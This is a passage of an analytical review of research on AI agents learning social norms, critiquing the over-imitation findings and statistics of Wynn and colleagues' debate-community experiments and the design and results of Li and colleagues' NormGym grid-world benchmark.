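The rules that the modules wrote show that these errors come from the inference and not from the editing. In one run the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's rule required the bolt, but also a star, the word "side" and "velmish", and gave a made-up purpose for each, such as using the star for secondary points in lists. In another run the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's rule required only "velmish". An editing model that followed either rule would copy habits.

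The transcripts contained enough information to avoid them. If one co-player never writes "velmish" and the other still shares reasoning with that co-player, "velmish" can't be the norm. A module could therefore discard anything that only one co-player does. The Theory of Mind prompt instructs the model to look for what appears in every co-player's response, but it lists the responses without naming the speakers.

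But the same prompt also includes a question about what is absent from the newcomer's messages, and a later step checks whether every newcomer message breaks the proposed rule. If the newcomer has learned to include the lightning bolt, the bolt no longer distinguishes it from the co-players, but the star and "velmish" still do, so the comparison now tends to pick out those habits. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts can be unsuitable when the newcomer already complies, but they did not test whether this is how the habits got into the rule.

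### What the copying does to a gain in adherence

Suppose two modules each raise norm adherence to 60%, but the newcomer copies each of its co-players' other habits 5% of the time with the first module and 60% of the time with the second. The newcomer separates the norm from those habits only with the first module. The second makes it resemble its co-players in general, and the gain in adherence could disappear in a group whose habits conflict or put the newcomer at a disadvantage if copied.

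In the earlier results, Gemma 4 31B raised adherence far more than the smaller models did. It may therefore have been better at reproducing patterns without being better at recognising norms. When Direct Edit copies a habit, it is only following its instruction to match the transcripts.

Some features of the measurement make the copying look worse than it may be. The over-imitation rate counts a message if it contains any of the habits. If a newcomer reproduces each of three habits 40% of the time, independently of one another, it will copy at least one of them in

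1 − 0.6³ = 78%

of its messages, even if it follows the norm at the same 40% rate. This could explain part of the finding that habits were more common than the norm. An ordinary word such as "side" will also turn up in some answers by chance. And a module that leaves every draft unchanged will score close to zero on both measures, which by itself produces a link between following norms and copying habits. A separate rate for each habit, minus the rate before the newcomer had seen any debates, would be easier to compare with adherence.

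It is also unclear whether the small improvement from the two sanction-based modules comes from attention to sanctions or from other instructions in their prompts. The Contrastive module's ban on special characters would suppress a copied star as well as a required one. The Theory of Mind module's prompts instruct the model to give the minimal rule and make no unnecessary changes to the draft. Infer + Edit has none of these instructions, so adding them to it as a prompt-only control would show whether attention to sanctions contributed anything.

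### A sonnet within 200 words

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words per message and gave the co-players habits that would use up much of that limit if copied, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The prompts for both the newcomer and its module included the limit. A newcomer that could distinguish the norm from these habits should still follow the norm but leave out habits like the sonnet.

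Instead, adherence and accuracy fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by over 50% with every module. Wynn and colleagues don't say whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If it is relative, Gemma's average adherence of 68.5% when there were no habits to copy would drop to about 34% or lower.

Adherence fell most for the combinations that had copied most when the habits took little effort to copy. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents did not become more selective. But they infer this from the drop in adherence, which could have other causes, and do not report how often the newcomers copied the demanding habits. A single symbol is harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets and numbered steps, so a module could miss the norm without copying anything. An editing model could also delete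 the symbol while shortening a message to fit the limit.

Copying one of the ten "expensive" habits may still leave enough room for the norm. A sonnet has 14 lines of about eight words, or roughly 110 words, which leaves about 90 for a short answer and an emoji. A newcomer that copied both the sonnet and the alphabet would run out of space, but another of the habits only requires synonyms in brackets after five words or phrases.

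The newcomer's standard instructions already ask for fewer than 200 words, so the experiment's word limit tightened an existing one. The published description does not explain how the experimenters enforced the stricter limit. If they cut off long messages, a newcomer could lose an answer or a closing word that it had written correctly. To isolate the effect of the stricter limit, they could test the habits that use many words with and without it and count how often the newcomer copies each one. A selective agent would copy these habits less often under the stricter limit.

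### Children and puzzle boxes

The term "over-imitation" comes from research on children. In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies and define it as copying actions that are visibly unnecessary for reaching a goal. In the first experiment of this kind, an adult retrieved a treat from a puzzle box using necessary and unnecessary actions. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees left out the unnecessary actions, but three- and four-year-old children copied them.

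Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy such actions because they take them for norms, and that they do so selectively. Children copy less when another explanation is available or when copying has a drawback. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which children copied an unnecessary action less often if it made the experimenter lose a valuable item. The agents' copying, by contrast, simply increased with their ability to follow norms.

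That cost fell on somebody else, so the children had to weigh one norm against the norm of not harming people. In the debate community, the newcomer bears the cost. A closer comparison is a study in which children raced an orangutan puppet to retrieve a reward. They kept using the inefficient method they had seen, even though it made them lose repeatedly. The evidence from children about the kind of cost the agents faced is therefore mixed, and the debate test has not been given to children.

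The agents' copying can also be defended. *Social Learning in the Real-World*, a study of people unaware that they were in an experiment, discusses an account known as "copy-all, refine later", which holds that it is useful to copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts with experience. Hoehl and colleagues likewise call copying a rational strategy when the observer can't see how a device works, and they don't count it as over-imitation. A newcomer in its first debates is in a similar position. If it leaves out the norm, it misses the co-players' reasoning, whereas an unnecessary "velmish" adds only one word.

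This is a good reason to copy in the first few debates, but a poor reason to keep copying through all 50. A newcomer that includes four unusual features can leave out one at a time and see whether the co-players still respond. Four such tests would identify a single norm, and the newcomer has up to 150 rounds. It could also learn by watching, since each co-player manages without the other's habits. Five-year-olds used this kind of evidence in one of the reviewed experiments. They stopped performing the extra actions after a second adult engaged with them and opened the box without those actions.

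The costly version only partly addresses this defence. It makes unnecessary copying harmful, but a newcomer that has not yet identified the norm still can't be sure that the sonnet is optional. A newcomer that kept copying sonnets late in the run, after many chances to see that they were unnecessary, would count against the defence. Wynn and colleagues report over-imitation as an overall rate, which combines early and late copying. Rates for each question would show whether the newcomer ever refines its behaviour.

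Even persistent copying could result from the modules rather than the base model. None of the four modules has a step for leaving out a feature to test whether it matters. The modules analyse transcripts and edit every message towards their current rule or examples, so once a newcomer gains access by copying everything, nothing prompts it to change. Wynn and colleagues present the copying as a limitation of current language models, but they ran the modules on only three models, all much weaker than the leading ones. Running a module that could plan such tests, using several different base models, would help to separate limitations of the scaffold from those of the model.

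### Adding parts to the Theory of Mind module

The experiment on the module's parts had no extra habits, so its results are only about adherence. Wynn and colleagues used the same models for the newcomer and co-players as in the main experiment, and used Qwen3 8B inside the module throughout. They tested two additions to the standard Theory of Mind module.

The first addition is second-order inference, which estimates what each co-player believes about the newcomer, including whether the newcomer knows the norm and seems to comply with it. This requires one more call per co-player, raising the number of calls after each debate from five to seven. The second addition prompts the model to attach a confidence score from 0 to 1 to its beliefs and includes the scores in later prompts. It needs no extra calls.

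Running the module with neither addition, with each one alone and with both gives a two-by-two design:

| | Without confidence | With confidence | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without second-order inference | 20.0% | 20.9% | +0.9 points |
| With second-order inference | 21.1% | 20.5% | −0.6 points |
| Effect of second-order inference | +1.1 points | −0.4 points | |

The interaction between the two additions is −0.4 − 1.1 = −1.5 points. At face value, each addition helps slightly on its own but hurts slightly when combined with the other. Infer + Edit, which Wynn and colleagues included for comparison, reached 2.1%.

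They also gave every version the same 50 questions in the same order, and generated the schedule for watching and participating separately so that extra model calls could not alter it. But they tested only six norms, one of each type, and ran each version once per norm with a single random seed. Five versions, each run on six norms for 50 debates, make 1,500 debates, although the paper gives the total as 1,000.

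### Why a one-point difference cannot be told from zero

The standard errors show how much the averages might change with a different set of six norms. They are 14.8 points for the standard module and 14.7 with second-order inference. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(14.8² + 14.7²) ≈ 21 points

and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 1.1-point gain would run from −40 to +42. The gain is about a twentieth of its standard error.

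This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both versions faced the same six norms. Most of the 14.8 points comes from some norms being much easier than others, which affects both versions alike. A paired comparison removes this variation by subtracting one version's adherence from the other's for each norm and measuring how much the six differences vary. For the same reason, overlapping error bars don't show that two versions perform equally well.

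Here are two invented sets of differences, in percentage points, with the same average as the published gain:

| | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 | Norm 4 | Norm 5 | Norm 6 | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain | +8.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| Small gains everywhere | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.1 | 0.1 |

Both rows could come from versions whose error bars overlap almost completely. In the first row, the 95% interval for the addition's average effect runs from about −2 to +5, so the average gain could easily be due to chance. In the second, the addition helps with every norm, and the 95% interval for its average effect excludes zero.

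The real results resemble the first row. Wynn and colleagues report that the gains were concentrated in the norm that requires exactly three paragraphs, while the changes for other norms were small or negative. If the differences varied as much as in the first row, reliably detecting a gain of 1.1 points would require about 75 norms, more than the 48 in the catalogue.

A paired comparison does not solve the problem of having only one seed. The debates in a run are not independent, because a module that finds the rule early can apply it in all the remaining debates. An average gain of 1.1 points over six norms could come from a gain of 6.6 points on one norm, or about three debates out of 50. A module could gain that much by chance if it found the rule three debates sooner. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how often this happens.

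The standard error also shows how uneven the results were. With six norms, 14.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.8 × √6 ≈ 36 points. With an average of 20%, the variation can be this large only if the module followed one norm about 90% of the time or more and the other five about 6% of the time on average. Neither addition could have helped much with the norm the module already followed. On the others, the module may have been failing at something more basic than judging what the co-players thought of the newcomer.

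The same unevenness affects the larger gap of 17.9 points between the standard module and Infer + Edit. Infer + Edit's average and standard error imply that it followed no norm more than about 9% of the time, so the one norm that the Theory of Mind module handled well accounts for at least three quarters of the gap. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning about other agents' beliefs, because the two modules also differ in their prompts and in the number of calls they make after a debate.

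Wynn and colleagues kept the simpler version of the module, which is sensible because two extra calls per debate brought no clear benefit. They call the experiment an ablation, but it only adds parts to the Theory of Mind module. Every version still records the newcomer's own beliefs and estimates what each co-player believes the norm to be, so the experiment doesn't show whether either step matters. Removing both steps would leave one call that compares the messages, one that updates the rule, and the usual edit. If that version also reached about 20%, the module would not need its theory-of-mind steps.

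## NormGym: frontier models learning norms from sanctions

Wynn and colleagues found that how well a norm module worked depended heavily on the model inside it, and that memory alone was not enough even for a Claude Sonnet model. The Concordia Contest had tested many scaffolds with one model. In NormGym, Li and colleagues instead tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one scaffold. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests in a familiar layout. All seven agents had the same memory and recorded their norm hypotheses in the same way, so the differences in their results probably come from the base models. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether the memory or the hypotheses helped any of them.

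### Learning the rules of a café

NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, each representing a public place such as a café, a bank or a library. Six to ten agents share it, wearing orange, green or blue shirts that mark their social group. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. One agent is a newcomer with two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision it causes and 20 for each violation of the norm. The environment carries out forbidden moves instead of blocking them, and marks the offender for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

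The 50 norms are arbitrary and fall into four families:

| Family | Norms | Example | What the newcomer has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door | Where it is going |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | The clock or its own earlier moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue bends one step left at the counter, then runs straight back | Where the others are standing |
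| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | Social groups, or who is using what |

For each norm, the newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. Simple path-planning programs control the other players, one of whom ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations. The newcomer then takes six tests under the same norm, three in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout it has not seen. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

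In this example, the norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom door. The moves are invented but follow the published rules. During the learning phase, the newcomer sits down, then leaves through the nearest exit, the bottom door. It gets a red cross and loses 20 points, and the model writes that the bottom door may be off limits, with a confidence of 0.6. Another newcomer enters with the same memory and sees others walk past that door to reach a different one. By step 200, the model's confidence has risen to 0.9.

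In a test, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave. If it leaves by the right-hand door in 24 steps, it earns 20 − 2.4 = 17.6 points. If it leaves by the bottom door in 20 steps, it earns 20 − 2 − 20 = −2. Task success, the share of the two goals reached, is 100% either way. Joint success requires reaching both goals without violations, so only the first route counts, because using the bottom door is a violation.

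Joint success is stricter than norm adherence because a single violation fails the whole episode. This matters most for norms that apply at every step. An agent with an independent 90% chance of obeying such a norm at each step would get through 30 steps without a violation in only about 4% of episodes (0.9³⁰).

### What the scaffold remembers

At each step, the base model receives a picture of the grid, the agents' positions in text, and its memory. It replies with its reasoning, an action, its current hypothesis about the norm, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The hypothesis therefore requires no extra model calls, unlike the updates in Wynn and colleagues' Theory of Mind module. According to the published description, the scaffold shows the confidence value to the model again, but no code acts on it.

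The memory contains the ten most recent steps, including the newcomer's reasoning at the time, and up to five older steps at which the newcomer broke the norm. Any other information is kept only if the model has included it in the hypothesis. After the learning phase, the scaffold copies the last hypothesis and its confidence into every test, and the model can no longer revise them.

The prompts tell every agent that a social norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation and that its goal in the learning phase is to infer the norm. A prompt-only control would normally supply hints like these. Because every agent has them here, they can't explain why one model did better than another, but they may have raised all the scores.

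### Results by model and by norm

The table gives joint success in the café, then in the new layouts.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0 / 0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
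| Best small model (Ministral-3-8B) | 8.3 / 8.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.1 | 6.1 / 6.1 | 3.3 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 / 100 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |

The three large models usually reached their goals, with task success between 86% and 96% in the café, so their failures were mostly norm violations. Their ranking depends on the norm: Claude Opus 5 was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at queues but worse at allocation. Gemini scored zero on procedure norms, but it may have obeyed them much of the time, since most of them apply at every step.

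The gap between the top two models is also less certain than it would be with 150 independent café tests per model. Each model went through the learning phase once per norm, and all three café tests for that norm used the same learned hypothesis. If a model tended to pass either all three tests or none, its 150 tests would be about as informative as 50 independent ones. The standard error of the 11-point gap would then be about 10 points, assuming the two models' results are independent of each other. The 31-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini would still be more than three standard errors.

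The other three small models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, had joint success between 0% and 1.3%. They also had trouble moving around, with task success as low as 3%, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they learn norms.

The most informative comparison is in the last row of the table, where Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm. Its failures in the café fell from 84 of 150 to 14, so most of its difficulty was in finding the norm. This was especially true for queues, where joint success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. Li and colleagues did not try this with the other models, so Gemini's failures on procedure norms could come from a wrong hypothesis or from losing count of the turns.

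Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. Their joint success, which counts only the best performance on each norm, was 88%. If each person had a 50% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would master it 94% of the time. Li and colleagues present the result as evidence that people can solve the tasks, not as an estimate of average human ability, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

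Li and colleagues also trained small reinforcement-learning networks from scratch for a million steps, with a separate network for each norm. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% elsewhere. Without penalties for violations or collisions, the simpler design reached every goal in the café but almost always broke the norm. With the penalties, its task success fell to 10.7% and it spent about 55% of its steps waiting, which would have scored well on a measure that counted only violations.

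### New layouts, the same norm and similar partners

The second set of tests changes the layout but not the norm. The co-players have new positions, goals and social groups, but the same kind of program controls them, and they now all obey the norm. The tests therefore measure whether a newcomer can apply what it learned in a different place, not whether it can cope with co-players who behave differently or enforce the norm inconsistently.

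Claude Opus 5 passed 83 of 150 tests in the café and 77 in the new layouts, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66 and 61, though its successes on access norms fell from 25 of 36 to 16. A written rule such as "leave through the left door" works as well in a library as in a café, but the trained networks had no such rule. Even without penalties, the simpler design's task success fell from 100% to 23.7% when the layout changed. This suggests that putting the norm into words helps it transfer, but the networks also lacked what a language model learns in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

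The norm also stays fixed during the learning phase. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on hidden decision rules that change without notice. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. Keeping the rules fixed raised the average across eight models by 6.2 points. A newcomer that learns a norm well once may therefore be slower to notice that the norm has changed.

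### Passing without knowing the norm

In the example of the forbidden bottom door, a newcomer that wrongly believed everyone had to leave through the right-hand door would pass every test, because acting on that belief never leads to a violation. NormGym includes the right-hand-door rule as a separate norm. Believing in extra rules also doesn't lower the score unless they stop the newcomer from finishing.

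The models wrote many such rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, split each final hypothesis into separate rules and compared them with the true norm. It classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious and 29% as restatements of the task. In one case, Claude Opus 5 described a queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Claude Opus 5 scored best despite its extra rules, which resemble the over-imitation in the debate community.

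Li and colleagues ran their decoy test on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already handled perfectly. The co-players' shared habit was either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. On one of those, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses. The model did better than the debate newcomers, but the test covers only norms it had already solved. A red cross also identifies the offending move much more clearly than "No response." A newcomer could copy the pauses and still get full marks, so the scores alone don't rule out over-imitation.

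The tests also lack a control for what the newcomer can learn during the test itself. Its co-players all obey the norm, so it could join a queue correctly by watching them, even with a useless hypothesis. Running the tests without the learning phase would show how much of the 55.3% came from the earlier 200 steps.

### Why the newcomers learned mostly from their own violations

Li and colleagues' main finding about learning is that the models' hypotheses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but it revised the hypothesis only after it was penalised itself.

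Li and colleagues treat this as a limitation of current models, but the scaffold may contribute to it. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt describes the violation in text and the memory stores it. When another agent breaks the norm, the published prompts contain no text about it. The model has to notice a red cross that appears in the picture for one step, and no record of it remains unless the model mentions it in its reasoning or hypothesis. An experimenter could include every agent's violations in the text and memory and see whether the difference shrinks.

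Even an ideal learner would show some difference, because one permitted move usually rules out fewer hypotheses than one penalty does. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way. Agents that infer rules by explicit probability calculations can learn from this kind of evidence. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), such agents quickly learned norms by observing experienced community members.

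Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, using the same scaffold. Training it to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' moves raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests), but the model still barely revised its hypotheses after watching other agents. Part of the gain may come from an earlier stage in which the model imitated successful runs by other models. The one version that skipped this stage scored the same as the untrained model.

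### The parts that nobody removed

Li and colleagues did not run any language-model agent without the memory, the norm hypothesis or the notice of its own sanctions. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm shows that a correct hypothesis is very useful, but not that having to write one down helps a model find it. They did run the reinforcement-learning networks without penalties, but the networks could still see the violation marks, so that run did not test removing the notice.

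A better way to test the hypothesis's contribution would be to replace it with a record of the penalised moves, of about the same length, and let the model draw its own conclusions. Deleting the hypothesis would not be a fair test because the scaffold carries nothing else from the learning phase into the tests, so the agent would start each test without anything it had learned in that phase.

The effect of the memory is just as uncertain. Hypotheses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though violations continued. The cause could be a limit of the models or the memory, which kept only the last ten steps and a few older penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol also had difficulty learning over time in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must discover. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of this difficulty to a scaffold that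 discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its internal reasoning and condensed long histories. A different memory might therefore change both the scores and the ranking in NormGym.

More memory doesn't always help. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), adding a memory scaffold improved none of ten models on long tasks and made six worse. But *AgentSpec* (2026) found that replacing a simple memory with a more structured one raised GPT-5 mini's score on a delivery task from 8.54 to 30.67. These results don't show whether NormGym's ten-step window helps or hurts Claude Opus 5.

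### Does a stronger model still need a written hypothesis?

There is fairly good evidence that a separate step for inferring rules can help small models. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a "thinker" that reviews failed actions and guesses the hidden rules of a simulated household or game. It raised the average scores of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by 14 to 19 points. The thinker had special training and made extra calls, so the gain did not come only from guessing the rules.

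Stronger models may need less of this machinery. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which the right key for each box depends on how many shapes are on the box. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it consistently with ten competing hypotheses, while GPT-5.2 could do so with one. When the keys were reliable, agents that wrote no hypotheses opened every box in under 15 attempts. But opening the boxes doesn't require knowing the rule, and these agents produced no rule to apply to new boxes. NormGym's tests require agents to learn rules they can apply to new cases.

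Other work gives conflicting evidence on scaffolds in general. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that scaffolds help less when the model has fewer errors left to correct. Claude Opus 5 failed almost half of its tests, so it still has many errors for a scaffold to correct. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that procedures supplied by developers still helped GPT-5.6 Sol in unfamiliar environments, but could not determine whether the benefit came from better organisation or extra computation.

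A frontier model probably needs a place to store its conclusions more than it needs a module that prompts it to draw them. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, written in a shorthand it had developed itself. NormGym could test this by giving Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either the ten-step memory or the full history, each with and without the hypothesis field. The amount of text carried into the tests would be the same in every condition. If the field helped only with the short memory, its main use would be storage. If it helped Gemini with both memories and Claude Opus 5 with neither, that would be evidence that stronger models can do without it.
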